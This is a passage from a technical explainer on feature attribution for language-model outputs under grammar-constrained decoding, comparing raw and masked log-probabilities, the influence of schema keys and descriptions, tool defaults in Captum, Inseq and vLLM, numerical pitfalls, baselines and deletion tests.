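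Which score is useful depends on the fault someone is looking for. The log p score shows that the model had no information that the label existed, while the log q score correctly shows that providing that information would not have changed the decoder's output.

### Code

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes between the programs the model tends to write, those the constraint allows, and those the task requires. The valid masses reflect how well the model fits the constraint, so a program can have valid masses near 1 at every step and still do the wrong thing.

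A typical grammar for a programming language fixes the syntax but doesn't limit names to those that have been defined. Suppose a prompt asks for the average cost of some items and supplies a list called `prices`. After `return sum(`, the model assigns a raw probability of 0.60 to `prices` and 0.30 to `costs`, a variable that doesn't exist. Other continuations that the grammar allows total 0.08, and those it forbids total 0.02.

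The word "cost" in the prompt raises the logit of `costs` at a rate of 1. Its score for the output `prices` is −0.30 under log p and −0.31 under log q. The two scores are close because the grammar permits both names and Z is 0.98. The choice between raw and masked scores should therefore matter little for most identifiers. It matters more at the start of the program, where the model might assign more probability to an explanation or a Markdown code fence than to code.

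A stricter constraint could also check which variables exist. It would forbid `costs`, and "cost" would then score zero under log q but still −0.30 under log p. The raw score shows that the prompt's wording nearly led the model to use the wrong name, a risk that returns if someone runs the model without the checker. If the prompt defines the variables, the grammar depends on the input, so deleting the definition of `prices` could change the mask as well as the model's probabilities.

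### Three routes from a schema to a value

So far the inputs have been words in the prompt. The developer also supplies the schema, which can influence a value in three ways.

The mask removes forbidden values. Many systems also put a copy of the schema in the prompt, where the model reads it like any other text. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of schemas enforced by prompt alone, puts the full JSON schema in the system prompt. The strictest version of that prompt adds that the response must begin with `{`. If a mask forces the brace, an explanation of log q gives that sentence no credit for the brace, though an explanation of log p may give it plenty.

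The schema can also affect values through its keys. Once the decoder has written a key, that key becomes part of the model's input for predicting the value. A forced key has zero log q attribution at the step where it is written, but that score doesn't measure the key's later effect on the value, which can be large.

### What the wording of a key can do

In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested this route on mathematics problems. The models wrote JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The reasoning field's key was either the neutral `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le varied the key independently in the schema shown in the prompt and in the schema enforced by the decoder, which gave four conditions. All four used greedy decoding with the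 same structure, decoding engine (XGrammar) and settings.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the seven models, in percent.

| Model | Neutral in both | Instruction in enforced key only | Instruction in prompt only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
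| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Changing only the enforced key raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for two, and the 95% confidence interval for each change excluded zero. The largest gain was 7.8 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest loss was 12.1 points, for Llama-3.2-3B.

On MATH500, only two of the seven effects were statistically clear, and both were negative. The DeepSeek model fell from 41.8% to 24.0%. On GSM8K, switching that model from greedy decoding to random sampling at a temperature of 0.8 turned a gain of 6.4 points into a loss of 13.4 points, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

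When the instruction appeared only in the enforced key, the prompt showed the model a schema with `steps`, but the decoder wrote a different key. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy in that condition but did best when both schemas contained the instruction, so the mismatch may have hurt it more than the wording did. Le also tested only one instructional key, so the results can't separate the effect of its meaning from the effects of its length or its oddness as a field name.

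Even so, the experiment shows that a forced key can change the value that follows. An attribution needs to separate this effect from the probability lost by forcing the key. Le's theoretical analysis does so by starting after the key is already in the text.

### What a description can do

A JSON schema can also attach a description to each field. The description never appears in the output and doesn't change which tokens the grammar allows, so it can affect the output only if the model reads it. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested whether models do. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by argument structure, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four labels were made-up words (`tomil`, `varek`, `selmo` and `drava`), so a model could learn their meaning only from the definitions. Lin placed the same definitions in the system prompt, the user prompt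 or the schema's description, and ran each condition five times on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Without definitions, most configurations scored near the 25% expected from guessing. With definitions only in the schema, they scored between 54% and 100%, so the definitions evidently reached the models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 12.5 and 11.3 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt than in the schema. The other eight configurations' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between the two placements.

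Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and put wrong ones in the schema, by swapping the definitions among the labels.

| Model, without reasoning | Correct definitions in system prompt | With wrong definitions added in schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
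| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far below chance, as expected if it was following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% with either placement, so the first experiment did not show how strongly the schema influenced the output. An attribution restricted to the system prompt would miss the schema's influence completely.

The schema's structure also had a large effect. When Lin added a required reasoning field before the label and left the definitions in the schema, GPT-4.1's score rose from 77.1% to 97.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. Here the mask allows extra text before the label, and that text becomes an input to the label.

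With only 48 messages, the smaller differences are uncertain. Repeating the runs measures how consistent a model is on these messages, but gives little information about how it would do on others. Each score behind the two placement gaps has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points from the choice of messages. The drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much too large for that error to explain. Lin also tried tasks with several fields and found no reliable effect of placement, so the results may not carry over to large schemas.

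Neither Le nor Lin computed attributions. They moved text and counted correct answers, which shows that keys and descriptions affect accuracy, but not how an attribution method would divide the credit.

### Removing the schema

Explanations of whole outputs usually rely on teacher forcing, which scores an existing output token by token instead of generating a new one. The forced keys and all earlier values therefore stay the same, and so does the set of allowed tokens at each step if the grammar doesn't depend on the prompt. Only the words in the prompt vary, including any copy of the schema it contains.

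A fixed key still influences the value, but the explanation won't show it. In the method of Liang and colleagues, for example, a token that is the same in both runs gets a contribution of exactly zero. You can measure a key's effect by replacing the key with a neutral one and scoring the value's tokens again. The score should cover only the value, because the two versions contain different key tokens.

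The question "What if there had been no schema?" can therefore mean several things. Suppose we switch off the mask and change nothing else. The raw log-probability of the stored output stays the same, so an explanation of log p assigns the mask no contribution. The masked log-probability falls to the raw one, so the mask's contribution is −(log Z₁ + … + log Zₙ). For `00000`, this is log 16, or 2.77, because masking raised its probability from 1/32 to 1/2. Measured by p*, the constraint's contribution is only log(32/17), or 0.63.

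Deleting the copy of the schema in the prompt is a different change, because the decoder still enforces the format. The raw score may drop sharply at every brace and key, but the masked score can change only where the grammar leaves a choice. A small change in log q therefore doesn't show that the schema hardly mattered, since the test left both the mask and the forced keys in place.

The effects of these routes aren't additive either. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, putting the instruction in the enforced key lowered the score by 12.1 points when the prompt's schema was neutral, but raised it by 5.0 points when the prompt's schema already contained the instruction. SHAP would average the two and give the key −3.5 points. The same calculation gives the prompt's copy +11.5, and the two values sum to the total gain of 8.0 points. But the average hides that the key helped when the two schemas matched,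 which is how most developers would use it.

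## How is each explanation computed, and what do tools explain by default?

A stored output is enough for both explanations if you can recover which tokens the grammar allowed at each step. Log p and log q then come from the same logits:

1. Save the token IDs that the decoder emitted, along with the schema, the engine's version and the sampling settings.
2. Start the parser at the beginning of the grammar. At each step, record the allowed set A, then advance the parser with the emitted token.
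3. Run the model on the prompt followed by the saved output. This is teacher forcing, so one pass gives the logits for every step.
4. At each step, take the log-softmax over the whole vocabulary to get log p of the emitted token, and over A alone to get log q.
5. Apply the same attribution method to both, with the same baseline, and report Z for each step beside the scores.

The token IDs matter because retokenizing the saved text may produce tokens that the decoder never emitted, which would also change the allowed sets.

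You can skip the second step by saving the masks during generation. AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a design document for running vLLM on Amazon's chips, describes a mask with one bit per vocabulary token. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each mask takes about 16 kilobytes, so the masks for a 200-token output take about 3.2 megabytes. Saving the masks also prevents a newer version of the engine from changing them by interpreting the schema differently.

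A replay has to match the original settings. Red Hat (2025) lists both XGrammar and Guidance as engines for vLLM, and the two can allow different tokens. vLLM also has a parser for models that reason before answering, and the grammar may not apply to the reasoning. According to AWS Neuron, vLLM enforces a schema when the developer requires a tool call, but when the call is optional, the model writes free text and software extracts any call afterwards. Every token is allowed in the optional case, so Z is 1 and log q equals log p.

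Two checks catch most mistakes. Every emitted token must be in A, the recovered set of allowed tokens, and under plain greedy decoding it must also have the highest logit in A, apart from near-ties.

Reporting Z has a precedent in folktexts, a library that asks language models numeric and multiple-choice questions. It warns the user when the total probability of the digit tokens falls below 0.5.

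### Keeping infinity out of the calculation

The minus infinities that block forbidden tokens are harmless in sampling, but they can break an attribution. The entropy of q multiplies each token's probability by its logarithm, which for a forbidden token means multiplying zero by minus infinity. Deletion subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity if it compares a forbidden token's masked log-probability before and after a change to the prompt. Both results are undefined, so the program returns "not a number", which spreads to everything calculated from it.

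Taking the log-softmax over only the allowed logits is safer than masking the forbidden ones. The forbidden logits never enter the calculation, so their gradients are zero and no infinities appear. Masking usually gives the same answer for an allowed token. But if the emitted token isn't in the allowed set A, masking produces an infinite score, whereas with only the allowed logits the lookup fails immediately and exposes the error.

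log Z is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits over A, minus the logarithm of the same sum over the whole vocabulary. In the battery example, these log-sums are 2.41 and 3.44, so log Z is −1.03. Adding up the allowed tokens' probabilities before taking the logarithm is riskier, because the 16-bit format float16 rounds probabilities below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. If this happens to every allowed token, log Z becomes minus infinity. When Z is very close to 1, the two log-sums are nearly equal and subtracting them loses precision. It is then more accurate to add up the forbidden tokens' probabilities and compute log(1 − that sum) with a function designed for small numbers, usually called log1p.

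You also need a copy of the logits from before masking, because vLLM's masking code overwrites the forbidden entries in place. Logits saved afterward can be used to compute q but not p.

### What Captum and Inseq explain

Captum is an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, a neural-network framework. Its language-model interface explains the log-probability, log p, by default. The interface's reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, lists the probability as an alternative target for methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt. Gradient methods can explain only the log-probability. In the source code, Captum takes the log-softmax over the whole vocabulary at each step, without applying a grammar, and adds up the values for the output's tokens.

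The code of Captum's language-model interface accepts only the two named targets, although *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states that users can also supply their own function of the logits, such as the entropy. A comment in the code lists custom functions as work still to do, and the reference page gave the same two options in March 2026.

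To explain log q, you can bypass Captum's language-model interface and use its general methods, which work on any function that returns a number. Your function would run the model on the prompt and the saved output, select the allowed logits and return log q. You can also modify the model to return masked logits, so that Captum's own log-softmax gives log q.

A few of the interface's other behaviors can cause trouble with JSON:

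- If you don't supply an output, Captum generates up to 25 tokens by greedy decoding. Unless you add a mask to the generation settings, the resulting heat map may explain "Sure, here is the JSON". Adding a mask changes the text that Captum scores, but the score is still log p.
- If you supply the output as a string, Captum tokenizes it again. Supplying the saved token IDs avoids this.
- The code has an option to skip chosen tokens, which looks like a convenient way to leave out braces. But Captum removes those tokens from the text before scoring it, so the model sees an object without its braces. It is better to keep the whole output and add up the scores for the value's tokens.

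Inseq, Sarti and colleagues' library, is more flexible. Its default target appears to be the raw probability of each token, but users can choose the log-probability, the entropy, the difference between two tokens' probabilities or a function of their own. None of the built-in targets includes a grammar mask, so to explain log q you would register a function that looks up the recovered A for the current step and normalizes over it. Naming the target explicitly is sensible anyway, because Nguyen found that rankings for the probability and the log-probability can differ considerably.

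In Inseq's documentation, Sarti and colleagues use "constrained" decoding to mean teacher forcing on a supplied text, which is easy to confuse with grammar-constrained decoding. They warn that teacher forcing has limitations when the text is very different from what the model would write, and a grammar can produce such text.

For methods such as Integrated Gradients, Inseq can also return the gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to. Sarti and colleagues used enough steps in their translation experiments to keep this gap below 0.05. The gap is worth checking separately for log p and log q, since log Z can change sharply along the path even when log q doesn't.

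### Log-probabilities from a server

Deletion doesn't need gradients, so it can use log-probabilities from a remote server. The explanation then depends on whether the server calculates those log-probabilities before or after it applies the grammar mask.

vLLM has four settings for this. Two return log-probabilities and two return logits, in each case either "raw" or "processed". The user guide says that the default, raw log-probabilities, comes from the model's output before adjustments such as temperature. From that, you would expect log p.

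Under a grammar, the raw setting probably returns log q. *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, a walkthrough of the source code, shows that the engine applies the grammar mask to the logits before passing them to the sampler. The vLLM sampler then computes its raw log-probabilities from these masked logits. AWS Neuron describes the same order for standard vLLM, although its FAQ places the mask more loosely in the "sampler layer". The user guide doesn't mention the grammar mask, so this conclusion comes from the code and may not hold for every version.

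The same restriction can therefore produce different log-probabilities depending on how the developer imposes it. vLLM also accepts a list of allowed token IDs, which the sampler applies after computing the raw log-probabilities. In the battery example, a list of the three labels should give log p = −1.44 for `positive`, while a grammar with the same labels should give log q = −0.41.

You can check whether a server reports probabilities from before or after the mask by requesting the most probable tokens at the label step. The server calculated them before applying the mask if `mixed` appears with a finite log-probability, and afterwards if the permitted labels' probabilities add up to 1.

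To get log p from a vLLM server, you can append the saved output to the prompt and request log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens. These log-probabilities should be unmasked, because the grammar restricts only the tokens that the server generates. If the response also includes log-probabilities for every allowed token, you can compute log q by renormalizing over them. That is easy for three labels but not for free text, where A may contain most of the vocabulary. These requests are also slow, because vLLM recomputes the whole prompt instead of reusing cached results.

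Forcing the saved output with a grammar that allows only that string doesn't work. If the string has only one tokenization, the grammar forces every token, and every attribution score is zero.

Some servers return no logits or probabilities to explain when the output is constrained. On the Amazon chips that AWS Neuron describes, structured output requires sampling on the chip, which returns only the chosen token IDs. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the Responses API returned log-probabilities for those models in ordinary text, but an empty list when the request included a JSON schema. This is one user's experience with older models, so the behavior may have changed. If it hasn't, in practice it affects only people without access to the model's weights, who can still change the prompt and compare outputs.

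Even a simple display of log-probabilities depends on whether the server calculates them before or after masking. ELI5, another explanation library, colors each output token by the log-probability that an API returns, with likely tokens in green. If the API returns values calculated after masking, every brace forced by the grammar would be green, even if another token was more likely before masking.

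Replaying an output in a different system can also change its log probabilities. In the forum post *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user reports that vLLM's values can be "quite far off" from those of Transformers, a widely used model library. vLLM uses 32-bit numbers for its log-softmax, but this can't restore precision that the logits have already lost. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Computing log p and log q in the same run is therefore safer than comparing one system's log p with another's log q.

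### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

The distribution q assumes that the decoder samples from the model's probabilities without any other adjustment. Many applications also set a temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. The probability of an allowed token becomes

exp(ℓ(v)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)/T), with the sum over the tokens w in A.

Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 in the battery example raises the masked probability of `positive` from 0.665 to 0.867. It also raises `negative`'s share of the weight among the permitted alternatives from 73% to 88%, so the explanation shifts toward a comparison with the closest alternative. The valid mass Z falls from 0.356 to 0.135 because `mixed` also gains from the sharpening, so reports of Z should include the temperature.

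Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Both remove tokens, as a grammar does, but which tokens they remove depends on the model's probabilities and therefore on the prompt.

This creates jumps that gradients don't capture. With top-p at 0.9, `positive` and `negative` have a combined masked probability of 0.910, so the sampler drops `neutral` and the probability of `positive` rises to 0.731. If a change to the prompt raises the logit of `neutral` from 0 to just over 0.116, the first two labels no longer reach 0.9, so `neutral` returns and the probability of `positive` drops to 0.658. The gradient on either side of the jump describes only the smooth changes. Integrated Gradients misses the jump for the same reason, so its scores no longer add up to the total change. Deletion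 captures the jump, but if removing a word pushes the output's own token out of the top-p group, the token's log-probability becomes minus infinity and the score is infinite.

A practical solution is to explain log q without the top-p cut and report the top-p setting separately. If the cut matters, you can fix the set of kept tokens to the one from the original prompt, but the explanation then won't cover why those tokens were kept.

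*vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* puts the grammar mask before top-k and top-p. The reverse order could leave no allowed token to sample. With top-p at 0.6, for instance, the unmasked battery distribution would keep only `mixed`, which the grammar forbids.

The prompt can also affect the output through repetition penalties. vLLM passes the prompt's tokens to the routine that calculates these penalties, so deleting the only mention of `positive` from a prompt could remove a penalty on that label. Neither p nor q includes this effect on decoding.

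Greedy decoding ignores temperature, since dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It also ignores top-k and top-p, because these filters always keep the most probable token. The useful number is the margin, which is the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit among the other allowed tokens. For the battery review, `positive` leads `negative` by 1. The output changes when the margin falls below zero, but a change in log q alone doesn't show whether the output would change.

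The margin compares two allowed tokens, so its attribution is the same before and after the mask. The best rival can change when you delete a word, so deletion methods should recompute it each time. If you include forbidden tokens in the search, the best rival is `mixed` and the margin is −1. The negative sign shows that the mask changed the decision.

### Baselines that break the format

A blank prompt is a common baseline for Integrated Gradients. It can be a poor baseline for structured output, because a model given no instructions is unlikely to write JSON.

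Completeness and the split of log p into log q and log Z show how much this matters. For a real prompt x and a baseline x′,

total for log p = [log q(x) − log q(x′)] + [log Z(x) − log Z(x′)].

If Z is tiny at the baseline, the second bracket is large. Suppose, as an invented example, that an output has a forced opening brace and a label, ignoring the other tokens. With the real prompt, the brace has a raw probability of 0.9, the labels have a valid mass of 0.95, and `positive` has a masked probability of 0.665. With a blank prompt, the three values fall to 0.001, 0.1 and 0.4. If the baseline blanks only the review and keeps the instructions, only the masked probability changes, again to 0.4.

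| Baseline | Total for log p | Part from log q | Part from log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 9.56 | 0.51 | 9.05 |
| Only the review blanked | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

With the blank prompt, 95% of the total comes from the format. The heat map for log p would mostly show which words made the model write JSON, even if the user wanted to know why the model rated the review positive.

Keeping the instructions in the baseline solves this, but it gives them a score of zero, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's gradient by its distance from the baseline. That is fine if the question is about the review, but if it is about the instructions, you could replace their wording with an alternative that still specifies JSON.

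Explaining log q instead of log p removes the second bracket, so using a blank prompt as the baseline distorts the scores less, but it can still mislead. Even without a review, the model assigns some labels a higher probability than others, perhaps because they are more common words, and every score is relative to those probabilities. The path from the baseline also passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any real text, where the model may behave erratically.

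Deletion has similar problems. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the prompt natural, such as swapping one city's name for another's. Their tool can also average over several replacements and treat related words, such as a city and its state, as a single input. In a classification prompt, this would mean replacing the review with other reviews while leaving the instructions and chat formatting unchanged.

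One of their examples shows why a natural baseline isn't enough. They asked a model to classify the film review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" as Positive or Negative and to output only that word. The prompt also contained four worked examples, and the baseline was the same prompt without them. All four examples received negative Shapley values for the output "Positive". Surprisingly, the lowest value, −0.2751, went to a positive example, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!"

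Miglani and colleagues conclude that the examples reduced the model's confidence in "Positive". But the interface explains the raw log-probability, which can fall because the examples moved probability from "Positive" to "Negative" or because they moved it from both labels to some other text. The four values add up to −0.565 in log-probability, so together the examples multiplied the raw probability of "Positive" by about 0.57. Scoring "Negative" in the same way would show how much of this drop remains under a mask that allows only the two labels.

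### Rescoring or regenerating

When a method changes the prompt, it can either rescore the original output or use the decoder to generate a new one. Captum always rescores the original output, calculating its log-probability under each altered prompt.

Rescoring and regeneration can give different results even for a single label. Suppose that deleting "the refund was quick" lowers the logit of `positive` from 2.0 to 1.2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The masked probability of `positive` falls from 0.665 to 0.472, so rescoring log q gives the phrase a score of 0.34. A greedy decoder would still output `positive`, because the logit of `negative` is only 1.0, so regeneration would show no effect. With random sampling, the share of outputs labeled `positive` would fall by 19 percentage points.

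Regeneration should use the same mask as the original output, because without it the altered prompt might produce ordinary prose with no fields to compare. The mask makes every completed output follow the schema, so you can compare values field by field even when the wording differs.

The comparison is harder when a schema offers alternatives. For example, a support agent might write either a refund with an `amount` or a reply with a `message`. If the altered prompt leads the decoder to choose the other option, the new object has different fields, and the allowed sets from the old output no longer apply. You can still compare the choice of action, but calculating log q for the new output requires a new replay.

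Random sampling also makes regeneration noisy. With 100 outputs per prompt, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 19-point effect but not a 5-point one. For a short list of labels with a fixed opening, calculating the masked probabilities directly is better.

Longer outputs need regeneration because earlier fields can change. Rescoring keeps the old reasoning field, which can hide the prompt's influence on the verdict, just as a fixed `French` hid the influence of Paris on `Bonjour`. Regeneration captures how deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the reasoning. To estimate how often the decoder would choose each label, you can sample, say, 50 reasoning fields for each prompt, calculate the masked probability of every label after each one, and average the results. This is less noisy than counting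 one sampled label per run.

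## How large is the disagreement, and how can an attribution be tested?

No published study appears to have computed attributions to both log p and log q for the same JSON or code output, so how much the two disagree in practice is unknown. The available evidence is indirect and comes from unconstrained answers and image models.

In the closest work on code, Tan and colleagues examined 270 programming failures of Qwen3-0.6B and found a usable pair of tokens to compare in about 20% of them. They attributed the difference between the two raw logits. Masking doesn't change that difference when the grammar allows both tokens, so this kind of result can't reveal a disagreement between p and q.

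### Five choices behind one attribution

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which together form an "attribution contract". The examples below apply the idea to constrained decoding, which Nguyen does not discuss.

| Choice | What it specifies | Example for a sentiment label |
|---|---|---|
| Score | the number to explain | log q of `positive` |
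| Conditioning | what stays fixed | the opening `{"sentiment": "` and the allowed set |
| Output | which part of the output to explain | the label |
| Process | how the model generates text | token by token, under a grammar |
| Eligible features | which inputs can receive credit | the words of the review |

Nguyen changed one choice at a time to see how much each matters. The tests used OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens and an all-zero baseline. The table lists the two correlations already mentioned and the remaining comparisons.

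| Rankings compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |
| own earlier tokens eligible and not eligible | 0.63 | 56% |

Lerma and Lucas suggested the log-probability as a third option besides the logit and the probability. Here it isn't clearly a compromise between the two, because its rank correlation with each is lower than their correlation with each other. However, its top five tokens overlap with the logit's more than the probability's top five do.

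In the last row, tokens the model had already written could also receive credit. They got 29% of it, compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The other 36% went to tokens that mark the structure of the chat. In a JSON object, many of the earlier tokens are braces and keys, so a similar share of the credit might go to text that the schema required.

These figures don't measure the effect of a mask, because the model answered without a grammar. The mask's effect could be smaller or larger, depending on how much probability the model assigns to the forbidden tokens.

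Some of the reordering may also be numerical error. Even with 200 steps, Integrated Gradients left a large part of the score change unexplained on this model, so two runs on the same score with different numbers of steps might not agree perfectly either. The correlation between two such runs would be a useful baseline for the correlations in the table.

### What the mask discards

Some networks output numbers that a fixed formula converts into a prediction. For example, a network that estimates where a person in a photo is looking may output three numbers that define an arrow, which the formula rescales to a length of 1. Doubling all three numbers makes the arrow longer but doesn't change its direction. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, propose that an input should get no credit for changes the formula discards. A part of the photo that affects only the arrow's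 length should therefore score zero, because it cannot affect the predicted direction.

They point out that softmax has the same property, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A mask followed by softmax discards more. Changing the forbidden logits has no effect on the probabilities, and neither does adding a constant to every allowed logit alone.

| Change in the logits | Raw logit of an allowed token | log p | log q |
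|---|---|---|---|
| all tokens rise equally | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| only the allowed tokens rise, all equally | changes | changes | unchanged |
| one forbidden token rises | unchanged | changes | unchanged |

If the prediction is the masked distribution, an attribution to log q therefore follows the rule. An attribution to log p breaks it, because it assigns credit to an instruction that raises the probability of every permitted label by the same factor. But if the prediction is the model's own distribution over the whole vocabulary, an attribution to log p follows the rule. The rule doesn't determine which distribution to explain, because it applies only after someone has decided what counts as the prediction.

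It also needs a smooth formula, and greedy decoding does not provide one. A small change in the logits nearly always leaves the chosen token the same, so applying the rule literally to that token would give almost every input a gradient score of zero.

Bin Zaqy and Bent tested the rule on artificial images with a known right answer. One half of each image set the direction of the arrow, and the other half set only its length. Separate branches of the network processed the halves, so the second half could not affect the prediction. They then measured each half's share of the absolute credit.

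For directions in three dimensions, Grad-CAM applied to the raw numbers put 72% of its credit on the irrelevant half, though this test used only 30 images. The share was about 50% for directions in a plane, tested on 500 images, and about 25% for rotations. In all three cases, versions that followed the rule put at least 99.9% of the credit on the relevant half.

The error was smaller when the two kinds of information shared part of the network. Over 35 training runs, as Bin Zaqy and Bent mixed more of the direction features into the branch that computed length, the gap between the two versions in the share of credit placed correctly fell from 63 to 40 percentage points. When a single network processed both halves, the Grad-CAM versions gave almost identical results, although that network also differed in other ways, such as its depth.

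A language model processes the format instructions and the review with the same network, so the 72% is a poor estimate of how much credit format would receive under log p. The experiment does show that the choice of target alone can shift most of the credit to an input that cannot affect the prediction.

### Why following the rule is not enough

Bin Zaqy and Bent also ran tests on real images, where the right answer is unknown. They removed the pixels with the highest scores and measured how much the prediction changed, assuming that a better attribution would produce a larger change.

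Removing the top 10% of pixels from photographs of eyes moved the predicted gaze by 4.52 degrees with ordinary Grad-CAM and by 6.50 degrees with the version that followed the rule, 44% more. The improvement appeared in all five trained networks. But these networks already rescaled their output to a length of 1, so there was no credit for length to remove. A simple method that covers patches of the image also did better than the new version in a comparison on one network.

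The improvement came from fixing a separate problem. Ordinary Grad-CAM explained the sum of the three output numbers, which reflects changes in the prediction along only one direction. The new version tracked changes in every direction the prediction could take.

A test on photographs of objects separated the two problems. The network predicted each object's rotation, and the researchers compared three targets over a range of deletion levels:

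| Target | Average movement after deletion |
|---|---|
| sum of the raw output numbers | 48.9° |
| one number that follows the rule | 49.2° |
| all directions of movement | 63.0° |

Following the rule with a single number made no detectable difference. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore recommend both checking an attribution for discarded changes and testing it by deletion.

A single masked log-probability can also miss a phrase's effect. In the battery review, suppose a phrase raises the logit of `neutral` at a rate of 1 and lowers the logit of `negative` at a rate of 0.37. These effects cancel in log q of `positive`, so the phrase scores zero even though it moves probability from `negative` to `neutral`. It also increases the margin by which `positive` beats `negative`, which is what matters for greedy decoding. Comparing `positive` with each of the other labels separately would reveal the effect.

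With Integrated Gradients, the scores can also depend on when the formula is applied. In one of Bin Zaqy and Bent's examples, an input that changed only the arrow's length scored −2.56 when they applied Integrated Gradients to the raw numbers and corrected for direction only at the end, but zero when they applied the formula at every point along the path.

Masking causes fewer problems because it discards the same changes everywhere on the path, provided the allowed set stays fixed. If you attribute each allowed logit separately and then combine the results using the final masked probabilities, an instruction that raises every label's logit equally still gets zero. But the scores no longer add up to the change in log q. In the review-word example, they total 0.27 instead of 0.38. Attributing log q directly avoids this.

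### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test of a text attribution removes words from the prompt one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and rescores the original output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output's score should fall faster than it does under random removal. An insertion test starts with a blank prompt and restores the highest-scoring words first, so the output's score should rise quickly. In either test, the area between the ranked and random curves measures how far the ranking outperforms a random one.

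In Nguyen's experiment, each test changed 12 positions and compared the ranking with five random orders. The ranking beat the random orders for 91% of the output tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, even though the scores often failed to add up to the right total. The size of this error correlated only weakly with test performance (−0.26 and −0.22). Checking that the scores add up therefore cannot replace a deletion test, at least on this model.

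Nguyen's rule for these tests is to change only the inputs that can receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the score that the attribution explains. Under a grammar, this means testing an attribution of log p by the change in log p, and an attribution of log q by the change in log q.

An invented example shows what happens otherwise. A prompt contains two instructions and two favorable phrases. The instructions raise the logits of both permitted labels, `positive` and `negative`, by 2 and by 1. The phrases raise only `positive`, by 1 and by 0.5. Without any of these, both labels would have a logit of 0, and the forbidden token `Sure` always has a logit of 3. Deleting one item at a time gives these scores for the output `positive`:

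| Item deleted | Fall in log p | Fall in log q |
|---|---|---|
| strong instruction | 0.69 | 0 |
| strong phrase | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| weak instruction | 0.24 | 0 |
| weak phrase | 0.18 | 0.11 |

A deletion test might now remove the top two items in each ranking:

| Ranking | Items removed | Fall in log p | Fall in log q |
|---|---|---|---|
| by log p | strong instruction, strong phrase | 1.44 | 0.27 |
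| by log q | strong phrase, weak phrase | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Both rankings are correct, and each does better than the other when the test measures the quantity it was computed to explain. Someone who tested them only by the change in q would conclude that the attribution to log p was worse, when the test had shown only that log p and log q are different quantities.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* found a large effect from a mismatch of this kind when it tested AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backward through a network's layers, on GPT-2. With the raw logit as the target, the total credit was negative in 99.5% of cases. Only 6% of the attributions counted as faithful when the test measured the target's probability, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. The paper measures probability because a raw logit can move in the opposite direction to the probability when all the logits shift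 together. That is a good reason to avoid the raw logit as a target, but the 6% doesn't show how well AttnLRP explained the logit.

The same paper used only sentences for which GPT-2 confidently predicted a content word. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been newlines and punctuation, which become more likely as the test destroys the context. This problem is likely to affect JSON too, since a deletion test that measures log p could go wrong in the same way on an object's commas and closing braces. Testing the values separately keeps the problem from affecting the result.

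Some tests measure the change in the whole distribution instead of one token's score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces an attribution method that explains the next token's logit, then tests it by how far the model's distribution over the full vocabulary moves. The paper uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the four-item example, deleting the strong instruction moves the raw distribution by 0.32 and the masked distribution by 0. To test an explanation of a masked system, you would calculate the distance between the two versions of q.

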